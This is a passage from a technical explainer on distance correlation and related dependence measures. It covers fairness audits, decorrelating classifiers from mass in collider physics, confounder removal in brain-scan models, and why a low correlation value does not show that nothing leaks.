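When the attribute has only a few categories, writing it as one yes-or-no column per category also reduces the computation without approximation. Multiplying M by those columns gives the same residuals as multiplying it by the whole table, and takes about n² steps per category. Only the initial calculation of M and the ranking residuals still takes n³ steps.

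### Distance correlation and HSIC

CONDOR's score has the form of a distance correlation, but it is equal to a normalised version of HSIC, the kernel measure of dependence. The distances in the third step are *squared* distances between residuals. In D̃_jk = K̃_jj + K̃_kk − 2K̃_jk, the first two terms each depend on only one of the two people, so double centring removes them. If H is the matrix that does the centring, then

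H·D̃·H = −2·H·K̃·H.

The sum of products of the two centred distance tables is therefore 4 times the corresponding sum for the centred similarity tables. The same factor of 4 appears in the denominator and cancels, leaving

score = tr(K̃_Ŷ·H·K̃_A·H) / √[tr(K̃_Ŷ·H·K̃_Ŷ·H) · tr(K̃_A·H·K̃_A·H)],

where tr means the sum of the diagonal entries.

This is an instance of a general equivalence. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2012), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, start from any kernel k that gives different points different features, and define the distance

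ρ(z, z′) = k(z, z) + k(z′, z′) − 2k(z, z′).

The squared distance covariance calculated with such distances is exactly 4 times the HSIC calculated with the kernels. Distances can also be converted to kernels. Ordinary distance covariance between single numbers corresponds to the kernel ½(|z| + |z′| − |z − z′|), so the V² of 0.448 in the five-age example is an HSIC of 0.112.

Sejdinovic and colleagues conclude that the usual distance is a reasonable choice but not always the most powerful one. In their simulations with wave-shaped dependence, distance covariance detected the dependence more often than a Gaussian kernel with a standard bandwidth did, and using an exponent below 1 on the distances improved detection further.

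The equivalence weakens CONDOR's claim to outperform KCI. The thesis gives KCI's statistic as the same expression, with the same residuals and normalisation. If the two methods give different results, the cause must be the kernels, the software or the p-value calculation. CONDOR used conditional randomisation, while KCI used a theoretical approximation. Running both with the same p-value method would have shown whether the score made any difference.

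### When opposite biases cancel

Ferrara proves that CONDOR's population score is zero if the ranking and the attribute are conditionally independent. The thesis does not prove the converse, which is false. One counterexample is a ranking of 400 people, half of them licensed and half from each group, with random order within the top half and within the bottom half.

| Applicants | Number | In top half | Ranking residual | Attribute residual | Product |
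|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed, group 1 | 100 | 90 | +0.15 | +0.5 | +0.075 |
| Licensed, group 0 | 100 | 60 | −0.15 | −0.5 | +0.075 |
| Unlicensed, group 1 | 100 | 10 | −0.15 | +0.5 | −0.075 |
| Unlicensed, group 0 | 100 | 40 | +0.15 | −0.5 | −0.075 |

Among licensed people, the share ranked in the top half is 30 percentage points higher for group 1 than for group 0. Among unlicensed people, it is 30 points higher for group 0. Across both groups, 75% of licensed people are in the top half, so the average residual for licensed people in group 1 is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15. The other ranking residuals are calculated the same way. Each attribute residual is +0.5 or −0.5 because both groups are equally common at each licence status.

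The products average zero. Because the order within each half is random, the same cancellation happens for every other feature of the ranking that a kernel could use. CONDOR's population score is therefore exactly 0, so a larger sample would not reveal the leak. Partial distance correlation is also 0. The stratified calculation detects the leak easily, with R = 0.35 between group and a place in the top half at each licence status. Conditional distance covariance would also detect it.

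Zhang and colleagues give a remedy that CONDOR's formulas omit. Before removing the effect of the permitted factor, they join that factor to one of the tested variables, here the attribute. The kernel then covers combinations such as "licensed and in group 1". The residual for this combination is +0.5 for licensed people in group 1, −0.5 for licensed people in group 0, and 0 for everyone unlicensed. Its average product with the ranking residual is 0.0375, so the biases no longer cancel. With suitable kernels, this version of the measure is zero only under conditional independence.

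Taking the square root of CONDOR's distances before centring them would also work here, because the ranking residuals are more spread out in group 0 than in group 1. But residuals can also differ in spread for legitimate reasons, so the score could be nonzero even when conditional independence holds. The conditional randomisation test would allow for that.

#### The "causally impossible" result

Ferrara combines CONDOR with a plain test of independence to classify the influence of an attribute:

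| Plain test finds dependence | Conditional test finds dependence | Classification in the thesis |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No influence |
| Yes | No | Indirect influence, through permitted factors |
| Yes | Yes | Direct influence |
| No | Yes | Causally impossible |

The 400-person ranking belongs in the last row. The top half contains 100 people from each group, so ranking and group are independent overall but dependent given the licence. The example also satisfies the thesis's three causal assumptions: the permitted factor affects the ranking, the ranking does not affect the permitted factor, and nothing in the model causes the attribute.

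The proof wrongly assumes that if one variable affects another, the two must be statistically dependent. Causal researchers call this assumption faithfulness, and it rules out effects that cancel exactly. The thesis does not list this assumption, although its theorem on detecting weak leaks includes a condition that excludes cancellation, and its introduction notes that opposite biases on different features can cancel out in a model's predictions.

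In practice, CONDOR would put this ranking in the first row, because both of its tests would usually find nothing. Ferrara reports that CONDOR never produced the "impossible" combination in the experiments. But in all the synthetic and mixed rankings, the attribute affected the score in the same direction for everyone, so this kind of cancellation could not occur. Exact cancellation is probably rare, but partial cancellation can also hide much of a leak.

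### Who decides which factors are legitimate?

Every method described here requires a list of permitted factors chosen in advance. Shi and colleagues note that choosing between plain independence and independence within each true label means choosing which group differences to remove. Which differences to remove is a legal and moral question that statistics cannot settle.

A permitted factor may itself reflect discrimination. If the licensing body had turned away people from group 0 for years, that discrimination would have caused the gap in licences. The first shortlisting model would reproduce the gap, and a conditional test would show no leak. Ferrara gives a similar example, in which a credit model rejects creditworthy minority applicants because its training data reflect historical redlining, the practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods.

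Adding permitted factors can also make a leak undetectable. If neighbourhood is a permitted factor and each neighbourhood contains only one ethnic group, ethnicity never varies within a stratum. The conditional distance covariance is then zero for every model. Conditional randomisation fails too, because every draw reproduces the real ethnicities, so the p-value is always 1.

Weaker proxies have the same effect to a lesser degree. Adult has 14 features besides income, so Ferrara's 12 task-relevant features appear to be everything except the two protected attributes. One of the remaining features records whether a person is a husband or a wife, so allowing for it makes any influence of sex hard to detect.

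An auditor should therefore fix the list of permitted factors before seeing the results, and report the plain distance correlation next to the conditional result. It also helps to report how strongly the permitted factors are related to the attribute (R = 0.4 in the licence example) and to repeat the test leaving out each disputed factor in turn. If a lender's model passes only when neighbourhood is on the list, the disagreement is about whether the lender may use neighbourhood.

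## How has it been used on nuisance variables in physics and medicine?

Leaking a nuisance variable can make scientific results wrong even when nobody would call the leak unfair. Particle physicists add distance correlation to a classifier's training objective so that its output does not depend on a particle's mass. In medicine, researchers have used distance correlation to check whether a network that diagnoses disease from brain scans has picked up the patient's age.

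### How a classifier creates a false bump

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN collides protons, and physicists call each recorded collision an event. Many events contain jets, narrow sprays of particles. In a search for W bosons, jets from a W boson are the signal, and the far more numerous jets from ordinary quarks and gluons are the background.

Physicists can calculate a jet's mass from the energies and directions of its particles. The masses of jets from W bosons cluster around 80 GeV, while those of background jets are spread smoothly over a wide range. Physicists can therefore estimate the background near 80 GeV from the number of jets on either side, and they count any excess over that estimate as signal.

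This only works if the background stays smooth after a classifier has rejected most of it. In an invented example, one classifier favours jets with masses near 80 GeV, and the other passes 5% of background jets at every mass:

| Mass (GeV) | Background jets | Pass the mass-dependent classifier | Pass the independent classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70 | 10,000 | 200 (2%) | 500 (5%) |
| 70–90 | 8,000 | 800 (10%) | 400 (5%) |
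| 90–110 | 6,400 | 128 (2%) | 320 (5%) |

With the mass-dependent classifier, averaging the counts in the two outer ranges predicts 164 background jets between 70 and 90 GeV, but 800 pass. The 636 extra background jets look like W bosons. With the mass-independent classifier, the same method predicts 410 jets, and 400 pass.

Kasieczka and Shih point out in *DisCo Fever* (2020) that a classifier's output can still depend on mass when mass is left out of the inputs, because other inputs can act as proxies for it. *ABCDisCo* (Kasieczka, Nachman and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the problem with three simulated variables. In the background data, the first two had a correlation of −0.8 and the third was independent of both. A classifier given only the second and third still produced outputs that varied with the first. When the researchers penalised that dependence, the classifier relied entirely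 on the third variable. It no longer leaked the first, but it also lost whatever the second could have contributed.

### The DisCo penalty

Kasieczka and Shih brought distance correlation into particle physics and nicknamed it DisCo. They trained classifiers to minimise

classification loss + λ · R²(output, mass),

and calculated R² only on the background jets in each batch. Signal jets really do cluster at one mass, so requiring independence among all jets together would penalise the classifier for recognising them. Only the background has to keep its shape. The penalty is therefore conditional on the true label, like equalised odds, but it covers only one of the two labels.

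Kasieczka and Shih used batches of 2,048 jets. They found that large batches made the penalty more stable, and that at this size the bias-corrected estimate had no practical benefit.

"DisCo Fever: Robust Networks Through Distance Correlation" tested a distance correlation penalty, called DisCo, on simulated jets with masses from 50 to 300 GeV. The tests followed an earlier study by ATLAS, one of the main experiments at the Large Hadron Collider. One classifier used calculated properties of each jet, and a more powerful one used images of 40 by 40 pixels. The paper mainly compared DisCo with adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict the mass from the classifier's output, and the classifier is trained to make that prediction fail. The two methods performed about equally well, but DisCo added only one setting, λ, while the adversary more than doubled the number of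 settings and could easily make training unstable.

An older, simpler method weights the training jets so that signal and background have the same mass distribution. In this test, it did about as well as a DisCo penalty of matching strength. However, it offers only one compromise between accuracy and independence, and it doesn't guarantee independence, because mass can still be related to combinations of other variables.

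Kasieczka and Shih did not judge any of these classifiers by distance correlation. They set the threshold so that half of the W jets passed, then measured two things:

- Background rejection, which is 1 divided by the share of background jets that pass. If 2% pass, the rejection is 50.
- The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the masses of all background jets and the masses of those that pass. It is 0 if the classifier leaves the shape of the background unchanged.

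The divergence is more relevant to a physicist than R² because it describes the background that remains at a threshold they might use, while R² combines all thresholds. Using a different measure also guards against a network that has learned to reduce the penalty without solving the problem.

At a divergence of about 0.001 bits, the image network left the shape of the background nearly unchanged. But with the strongest penalties, it performed no better than the simpler network. Much of its advantage may have come from information related to mass.

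### Estimating background from four counts

Independence has a second use in particle physics. If two classifiers have independent outputs for background events, physicists can calculate how much background passes both without relying on a simulation of it. They set a threshold on each classifier and count the events in four regions:

- A: events that pass both thresholds, where most of the signal should be
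- B: events that pass only the first
- C: events that pass only the second
- D: events that pass neither

Under independence, passing the first threshold has no effect on the odds of passing the second. The ratio of A to B is then the same as the ratio of C to D, apart from chance variation, so

N_A = N_B · N_C / N_D.

Any events in A beyond this number are possible signal. The sensitive variable for each classifier is now the other classifier's output, and a leak between them leads directly to a wrong prediction. Suppose there are 100,000 background events and no signal, and each classifier passes 10% of them:

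| Region | Independent outputs | Slightly dependent outputs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| B | 9,000 | 8,800 |
| C | 9,000 | 8,800 |
| D | 81,000 | 81,200 |
| Prediction for A | 1,000 | 954 |

In the last column, physicists would find 246 more events than they predicted. This excess is entirely background and is about seven times the standard error. Yet the distance correlation between the two pass-or-fail decisions is only R = 0.022 (R² = 0.0005).

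The reason is that a small covariance matters a great deal when few events pass both thresholds. If N is the total number of events and Cov is the covariance between the two decisions (coded as 1 for pass and 0 for fail), then

N_A·N_D − N_B·N_C = N² · Cov.

Dividing both sides by N_A·N_D gives the share of the background in A that the prediction misses. Physicists call this error non-closure. The next table shows it for decisions with a positive dependence of R = 0.01, or R² = 0.0001:

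| Background passing each threshold | Passing both if independent | Share of the background in A that the prediction misses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 4% |
| 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 18% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 51% |

Searches for rare particles need strict thresholds, so they are in the lower part of this table. Negative dependence instead makes the prediction too high, which can hide a real signal. R doesn't show whether the dependence is positive or negative.

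#### Training two independent classifiers

Physicists traditionally chose the two variables by hand, using their knowledge of which quantities should be unrelated. Kasieczka and colleagues train them instead. In their Single DisCo method, one variable is a fixed quantity such as mass, and a network learns a classifier that is independent of it. In Double DisCo, two networks learn together with the objective

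loss of classifier f + loss of classifier g + λ · R²(f, g),

where R² again covers only background events.

They found that a penalty over all background events was not always enough. When they trained classifiers to recognise jets from top quarks, they added a second R² term for the background events in the upper half of both outputs. This made the predictions more stable at strict thresholds, where they depend on the extreme tails of the background.

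Besides independence, the method needs B and C to contain few signal events, because these raise the prediction for A and make a real excess look smaller. Kasieczka and colleagues reconstructed an ATLAS search for squarks (hypothetical partners of quarks) that used two hand-picked variables. They estimate that signal in B and C would have hidden 40% to 80% of any excess. Both DisCo methods reduced this effect considerably and also rejected more background.

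#### When a low value isn't enough

CMS, the collider's other large general-purpose experiment, extended the method in *Machine learning method for enforcing variable independence in background estimation* (2025). CMS found that some trained networks had a low distance correlation but were useless for estimating background, so it added the prediction error itself to the training objective:

[(N_A·N_D − N_B·N_C) / (N_A·N_D + N_B·N_C)]².

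A network can't learn directly from counts, because a tiny change in an output either moves an event across a threshold or has no effect. CMS therefore replaced each sharp threshold with a steep curve, so that an event close to the boundary counts partly on each side. CMS also changed the thresholds at random from batch to batch, to keep the network from working well for only one choice of thresholds.

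CMS compared training with the DisCo penalty alone, the new term alone, and both together. Using both gave the lowest average prediction error and the best sensitivity to signal. The experiments also revealed two ways in which training can go wrong:

- **Four corners.** If the penalties are too strong, events pile up in the corners of the plane formed by the two outputs. Distance correlation is close to 0 and the prediction for A is accurate, but the classifiers do a poor job of separating signal from background.
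- **Hard edge.** When CMS penalised dependence only among background events, nearly all of the background ended up below 0.5 on both outputs. The outputs were independent there, but clearly dependent among the few background events above 0.5. CMS avoided this by applying the penalty to signal events as well.

The hard edge is especially relevant to audits because a small group of events, like a small minority group, has little influence on distance correlation. In this case, though, those events are in or near the region being searched.

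### Collider searches in 2025 and 2026

CMS used the extended method in *Search for top squarks in final states with many light-flavor jets* (2025). To allow for any remaining dependence, it multiplied each prediction by a correction factor, the simulated background in A divided by the prediction from the other three regions. Perfect independence would give a factor of 1. The 60 factors ranged from 0.875 to 1.887, so the worst uncorrected prediction was only 53% of the simulated background.

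CMS then checked the corrected predictions on real collisions. It couldn't use region A, which might contain signal, so it divided parts of B, C and D into four smaller regions each and predicted one from the other three. The remaining errors were between 3% and 15%. The error was only 8% for the factor of 1.887, because the simulation reproduced the dependence well. A large leak does little harm here if physicists can measure it accurately. There was too little usable data to run this check on events with the most jets, and the uncertainty from the simulation reached 96% in one category.

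*Search for resonant production of lepton-enriched semivisible jets in proton-proton collisions* (2026), also by CMS, looked for jets in which some particles escape detection. CMS needed a background estimate at each value of a mass variable, so it used three DisCo terms, one between the two classifiers and one between each classifier and the mass. The distance correlation between the two classifiers was 0.001 to 0.005 on simulated background. CMS doesn't specify whether this is R or R², but if it is R², R is between 0.03 and 0.07.

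CMS describes this as an excellent level of decorrelation, but when it compared predicted and actual counts in a set of real events that should contain little signal, they differed by up to 10% in two of the three analyses and up to 15% in the other. CMS included these differences as uncertainties in the final result and found no sign of new particles.

#### An excess that depends on the correction

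The ATLAS paper *Search for the low-mass isotropic signature of QCD instantons in pp collisions* (2026) shows that a lot can depend on a very small leak. Instantons are a predicted effect of the strong nuclear force that no experiment has confirmed. ATLAS trained two classifiers with a distance correlation (DisCo) penalty on background events, in batches of 10,000, and reached a DisCo value of 0.0001.

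This is probably R², which would make R about 0.01. Completely unrelated outputs would typically give a plug-in R² of 0.0001 or slightly more in a sample of 10,000, so the value alone shows no sign of dependence. But in the same type of simulation that ATLAS used for training, the background prediction was wrong by up to 20% in the signal region. ATLAS attributes this error to imperfect independence at high classifier values, and notes that the penalty allows local correlations. This resembles the hard edge that CMS found when it penalised only background events, although ATLAS doesn't make that comparison.

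An error of that size matters because the possible signal is small. ATLAS counted 32,789 events in the signal region and attributed about 28,800 to background and 3,900 to instantons. An extra 14% of background would account for the whole excess. ATLAS therefore corrected its predictions using the average of three simulations and treated the disagreements between simulation and prediction as uncertainties.

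The excess is 3.5 standard deviations, short of the five that physicists usually require for a discovery. It falls to 3.0 when the correction is based on only one of the simulations. ATLAS also applied the method to two sets of higher-energy events, where it expected almost no instantons, and found none. The largest uncertainty in the estimated signal still comes from the failure of the four-region prediction in simulation.

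### Brain scans and age

Medical models can also rely on the wrong information. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* cites earlier findings that the accuracy of pneumonia detection from chest X-rays varies substantially between hospitals, and that COVID-19 detection models could exploit factors unrelated to the disease. *Adversarial confound regression and uncertainty measurements to classify heterogeneous clinical MRI* warns that models that read brain scans can do the same when technical and demographic variables are imbalanced.

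Researchers call a factor a confounder if it influences both the scan and the diagnosis. *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications* (Zhao, Adeli and Pohl, 2020) studied a network that detects HIV from brain scans. The 122 patients were 51 years old on average, and the 223 healthy controls were 45. Brains change with age, so a network could do better than chance by labelling older brains as HIV-positive. Age is the nuisance variable here, although in lending it would be a protected attribute.

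They used a form of adversarial training. One part of the network turns a scan into a list of features, a second predicts HIV from those features, and a third predicts the person's age from them. Training adjusts the first part so that its features make the HIV prediction more accurate and the age prediction less accurate.

The part of the model that predicts age was trained only on controls. HIV may accelerate brain ageing, so making the features unrelated to age across all participants could also remove real signs of the disease. Among controls, any relation between the features and age reflects normal ageing.

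Distance correlation was not used in training, so it provided a separate check on the result. The table compares an ordinary network with the confounder-free one. Balanced accuracy is the average of two percentages: the patients the network classified correctly and the controls it classified correctly.

| Measure | Ordinary network | Confounder-free network |
|---|---|---|
| Distance correlation between features and age | 0.21 | 0.07 |
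| Mutual information between features and age | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Pearson correlation between actual age and age predicted from the features | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Balanced accuracy, all participants | 71.6% | 74.1% |
| Balanced accuracy, age-matched participants | 68.4% | 74.2% |
| Younger patients correctly identified, age-matched participants | 36.3% | 62.7% |

All three measures of dependence fell sharply, and accuracy improved. The improvement was statistically significant among age-matched participants (p = 0.035) but could be due to chance among all participants (p = 0.068). The ordinary network had missed nearly two-thirds of the younger patients, apparently because it associated young brains with health. It also relied on areas near the ventricles and cerebellum, which are important markers of ageing, while the new network relied more on regions that other research links to HIV.

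The distance correlations of 0.21 and 0.07 are hard to interpret on their own. Zhao and colleagues label them "dcor", which could mean R or R². If they are R², the corresponding values of R are 0.46 and 0.26. Either way, it would be hard to guess from 0.21 that a second model could predict age almost perfectly from the same features. Low values are normal for long lists of features, so the fall from 0.21 to 0.07 is more informative than either value alone. Both values were also computed from the network's internal features, and the network may not use everything in those features when it makes a diagnosis.

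#### Accuracy can fall when a leak closes

In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues predicted sex from the brain scans of 674 adolescents. The girls were on average further into puberty than the boys, so the ordinary network tended to label less developed girls as boys. The table shows balanced accuracy for the ordinary network and for three versions of the confounder-free network, which differ in whose scans they used to learn the effects of puberty.

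| Network | All participants | Matched for puberty | Earlier stages of puberty, matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.3% | 87.3% | 79.5% |
| Confounder-free, boys only | 88.8% | 88.5% | 87.8% |
| Confounder-free, girls only | 85.2% | 84.3% | 78.2% |
| Confounder-free, both sexes | 83.0% | 83.3% | 74.1% |

The ordinary network has the highest accuracy on all participants because puberty stage helps it predict sex in this sample. The version that used only boys does better when boys and girls are at similar stages, so comparing the networks only on the full sample would lead to choosing the wrong one.

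The choice of comparison group mattered as much as the method. Using both sexes treats any feature related to puberty as a leak, including features that differ between boys and girls for other reasons. That version was less accurate than the ordinary network in every column. Using only girls was not much better, and the researchers could not have known in advance from the method alone to choose boys.

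### Checking the consequences of a leak

Physicists can check directly whether leftover dependence affects their result. They predict a count, compare it with the actual count where they expect little signal, and include any difference as a correction or uncertainty. About 1,000 events are enough to measure a count to within 3%, and CMS had roughly 100 million simulated background events for its method study. The check is weakest in the signal region, where physicists have to assume that the dependence behaves as it does in simulation or in neighbouring regions.

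Zhao and colleagues compared age-matched patients and controls, which shows how well a network performs when age no longer helps. This is the closest their work comes to a check like N_A = N_B·N_C/N_D, because medicine has no equation that a sound diagnosis must satisfy. But matching discards data. With 122 patients and 122 controls, a balanced accuracy of 74% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so only a large effect would be visible.

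Matching also works only if the variable was recorded and the groups overlap on it. If all the patients had been scanned on one machine and all the controls on another, no patient could be matched to a control by scanner. Researchers would then need scans from another hospital that scanned both groups on the same machine.

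## Does a low value show that nothing leaks?

A low value does not show that nothing leaks. A population distance correlation R of exactly 0 means that the output and the sensitive variable are independent, but an audit can only estimate R from a sample. R can also be very close to 0 even when the output reveals the sensitive variable perfectly.

### A leak in the third decimal place

Suppose a lender scores two groups of equal size, A and B, and each group's scores are spread evenly over 0.00, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99. The lender's software then adds 0.001 to every score in group A. Anyone can now tell an applicant's group from the third decimal of the score.

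The formula for gaps in approval rates gives R. A threshold between 0.420 and 0.421 approves the 1% of group A who score 0.421 and refuses the 1% of group B who score 0.420, so the gap is 1 percentage point. There are 100 such ranges, each 0.001 wide, and the gap is zero everywhere else. The integral of the squared gap is therefore 0.01² × 0.1 = 0.00001, and V² is a quarter of that. Normalising gives R² = 0.000024 and R = 0.005.

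Unrelated scores and groups would, on average, give a higher plug-in value than this in any sample of fewer than about 67,000 records. A test at the 5% level needs about 120,000 records for a 50% chance of detecting the leak. Someone who thought to check the third decimal could detect it with data from about 20 people, since the chance of sorting 20 people correctly by luck is one in a million.

R is so low because large distances dominate it. The average score distance is 0.33330 between two people in the same group and 0.33331 between people in different groups. If two people from different groups differ in the first two decimals, the extra 0.001 lengthens their distance as often as it shortens it, so it doesn't change the average. The average rises only because 1% of pairs from different groups have the same first two decimals, and the extra 0.001 raises their distance from 0 to 0.001.

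The weight function leads to the same conclusion. A wave that repeats every 0.002 is at a peak for everyone in group B and at a trough for everyone in group A. But its frequency is 500 times that of a wave that repeats once over the whole range of scores, so its weight is 1/250,000 as large. Replacing the scores with ranks raises R only to 0.011.

This leak hardly matters for lending decisions, because the gap in approval rates is zero at 90% of thresholds and never exceeds 1 percentage point. But it is as bad as a leak can be for privacy, because publishing the scores would reveal everyone's group. Rounding the scores to two decimals would eliminate the leak.

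Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz (2021), in *Honest-but-Curious Nets*, showed that a model's developer can deliberately hide a sensitive attribute in a single score. They trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a person in a photograph was smiling, and its output also let them infer whether the person was white. In their simplest construction, the output is a weighted sum of two yes-or-no answers, one for the stated task and one for the hidden attribute. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the output is always 0, 0.2, 0.8 or 1, and each value reveals both answers. If the two answers are independent and evenly split, R between the output and the hidden attribute is 0.37. Weights of 0.99 and 0.01 would reduce R to 0.07, but anyone who knew the weights could still recover both answers from the output.

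Malekzadeh and colleagues also found that ordinary classifiers revealed little about sensitive attributes through their outputs. Very fine leaks are therefore a greater concern when a developer has a motive to hide one or has trained the model to have a low distance correlation.

### Relationships that oscillate or cover a small range

Less extreme patterns cause the same problem. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and divided into m equal bands, with everyone in the first band in group A, everyone in the second in group B, and so on. The score always determines the group, but the gap in approval rates only rises to 2/m across one band before falling back to zero across the next, so R ≈ 1.78/m.

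| Bands | R | Records for an even chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | Under 20 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 90 |
| 20 | 0.089 | 360 |
| 100 | 0.018 | 9,000 |

Doubling the number of bands halves R and quadruples the number of records needed. A leak confined to a small range of scores is also hard to detect. If everyone in the top 1% of scores belongs to group A and the groups are evenly mixed below that, R is again 0.018.

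Other tests do better on such patterns. Reshef and colleagues compared the power of distance correlation and several other measures on many types of relationship. Their own total information coefficient and a measure by Heller and Gorfine did best overall. The total information coefficient lays many grids over a scatter plot and adds up how much a point's row helps predict its column in each grid. They found no type of relationship that it was especially bad at detecting. But the number of cells in a grid has to grow more slowly than the sample, so with a small sample the test would still miss a leak as fine as the one in the third decimal.

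### Training a classifier to guess the sensitive variable

A natural complement to distance correlation is a classifier trained to predict the sensitive variable from the model's output and tested on records it has not seen. If the classifier succeeds, the output leaks the variable, but it may fail simply because it is too weak.

In the third-decimal example, a logistic regression in effect picks one threshold on the score, so it could be right at most 50.5% of the time, however much data it had. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts the group of the training record with the closest score, would be right 99% of the time after training on 1,000 records but only about 56% of the time after training on 100, because most test scores would not have appeared in the training data. An auditor would need several hundred test records to distinguish 56% accuracy from guessing.

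A classifier's accuracy can also fail to reveal a leak. The lender in the earlier example approved half of all applicants but refused every member of a group that made up 5% of them. Only 10% of refused applicants belong to that group, so the best guess is always that an applicant belongs to the majority, which is right 95% of the time with or without the decision. Accuracy would therefore show no leak, although R is 0.23. Balanced accuracy, which gives both groups equal weight, would reveal it, as would comparing the classifier's predicted probabilities with the applicants' actual groups.

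Politis and Pappas (2026), in *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*, show how often such classifiers are unreliable. They re-examined attempts to hide private text in language models that run partly on a user's device and partly on a server. In one campaign, each of the 24 classifiers had to find a leak known to be present, and find nothing once the labels were shuffled, before it could be used. Only four passed both checks. Those four were still enough to prove leaks in 13 of 19 configurations, because a leak found by a sound classifier is real even if other classifiers are weak. Politis and Pappas classify the privacy of the other six configurations as undetermined.

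In another of the campaigns, the data were misaligned by one position, so the classifier was predicting the next piece of text instead of recovering the current one. An auditor who matches scores to the wrong people's ages would have the same problem, and distance correlation would not reveal the mistake either.

Distance correlation works well alongside classifiers. It has no settings to choose and detects broad patterns in small samples, while classifiers can find finer patterns, especially if the auditor trains both a simple one and a flexible one. The auditor should also shuffle the groups in a copy of the data, plant a leak of known size, and check which methods find it. If the auditor runs all three tests, setting the threshold for each at one-third of 5%, or about 1.7%, keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

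### Mutual information and other measures

Several other measures can detect non-linear dependence:

- Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the output reduces uncertainty about the sensitive variable, usually in bits.
- Maximal correlation, also called HGR after Hirschfeld, Gebelein and Rényi, is the highest Pearson correlation that any transformations of the two variables can produce.
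- Chatterjee's coefficient, named after the statistician Sourav Chatterjee, sorts the records by one variable and checks how much the other changes between neighbours.
- Conditional-mean measures compare the average output at each value of the sensitive variable. One of them, DPVar, is the variance of those averages.

The first three measures are zero only when the output and the sensitive variable are independent, but DPVar is zero whenever the averages are equal. The table gives population values for four earlier examples. It shows Chatterjee's coefficient for predicting the sensitive variable from the output, and DPVar as a share of the variance in outputs.

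| Example | R | Mutual information (bits) | Maximal correlation | Chatterjee | DPVar share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third decimal | 0.005 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% |
| Two groups with equal average scores | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Five ages | 0.52 | 1.52 | 1 | 0.25 | 100% |
| Yes-or-no decisions, 20-point gap | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 4% |

#### Maximal correlation and mutual information

Both of these show the third-decimal leak at full strength, but only if the auditor knows the population. In a sample where every score is different, some transformation matches each score to the right group, so the sample maximal correlation is 1 even if nothing leaks. The auditor therefore has to restrict the transformations, and that restriction determines which leaks can be detected. Kong, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes*, say there is no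 known way to estimate maximal correlation accurately when the attribute is continuous.

Mutual information has a similar problem. If an auditor sorts the scores into bins 0.01 wide, the estimate misses the leak in the third decimal place. Bins 0.001 wide reveal it, but narrow bins also make unrelated variables look dependent in a small sample. Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026) write in *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair* that mutual information is demanding to estimate and harder to interpret for continuous, ordered attributes such as age.

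Some methods avoid bins by training a network to find a lower bound on mutual information. A bound near zero doesn't show that little leaks. Politis and Pappas point out that a network that always returns zero gives a bound of zero, even if the output being tested exactly copies an input with 256 equally likely values, which leaks 8 bits.

Like R, mutual information is an average over people. *The Hidden Cost of Correlation* (2025) gives an example in which one attribute completely determines another for 40% of the population. The two attributes have a Pearson correlation of 0.357 and a normalised mutual information of 0.164, which most people would call weak, but the leak is as large as it can be by the paper's worst-case measure of privacy.

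#### Chatterjee's coefficient

This coefficient has no settings to choose, and computing it takes little more than one sort. For two equal groups it is about 1 − 2S/n, where S is the number of times the group changes between neighboring records when they are sorted by score. In the third-decimal example, there are only 200 different scores and everyone with the same score is in the same group, so S can't exceed 199. A sample of 1,000 records would give a coefficient of about 0.6, while chance alone would typically give one within 0.03 of zero. Distance correlation needs over 100 times as many records to find the same leak.

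This coefficient has the opposite weakness to distance correlation. It compares only neighbours, so it is poor at detecting broad differences, which add up over large distances. With a 20-point gap in approval rates, the coefficient is just 0.04, and it needs about 1,700 records for an even chance of detecting the gap, while distance correlation needs about 100. The coefficient also depends on the direction of prediction. In the five-age example, it is 0.25 for predicting age from score and 1 for predicting score from age.

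#### Conditional-mean measures

DPVar suits an auditor who only cares about average scores. Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026) argue in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* that forcing full independence in that situation can reduce accuracy for no benefit. DPVar, expressed as a share of variance, is also easier to explain than R. However, it completely misses the leak in the example with equal average scores.

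With a continuous attribute, few people share the same value, so the averages have to be estimated from people with similar values. An older measure, generalised demographic parity, does this by smoothing over a grid. Petrulionyte and colleagues calculate that a grid with 18 values for each of ten attributes would have 3.6 trillion points. They instead train a second network to predict the model's output from the attributes. To evaluate a finished model, they fit this network on half of the test data, calculate DPVar on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two results. The result still depends on how well the second network predicts the model's output.

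Kong and colleagues propose a measure that compares the distribution of the model's output at each value of the sensitive attribute with the output's overall distribution. If the comparisons are flexible enough, the measure is zero only when the output and the attribute are independent. It also relies on smoothing, so if the attribute is age, for example, the auditor must decide how close two people's ages have to be to count as similar.

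### Models trained to have a low distance correlation

A low value is weaker evidence that nothing leaks if the developer trained the model to produce it. Training reinforces any change that reduces the penalty on distance correlation, including changes that move information about the sensitive variable into patterns the measure barely detects.

The clearest evidence comes from split learning, which divides a network between a client, such as a hospital, and a server. The client runs the first layers on its private images and sends the output, called activations, to the server, which runs the rest. In *NoPeek*, Vepakomma, Singh and colleagues (2020) trained such networks with a penalty on the distance correlation between images and activations. The penalty lowered the correlation from 0.6 to 0.22 and reduced accuracy much less. (Their published code returns R, so R² fell from 0.36 to 0.05.)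 They then trained another network to rebuild the images from the activations. Most of the rebuilt faces were unidentifiable and resembled the average face in the data. Vepakomma and colleagues acknowledged that a better reconstruction network might exist.

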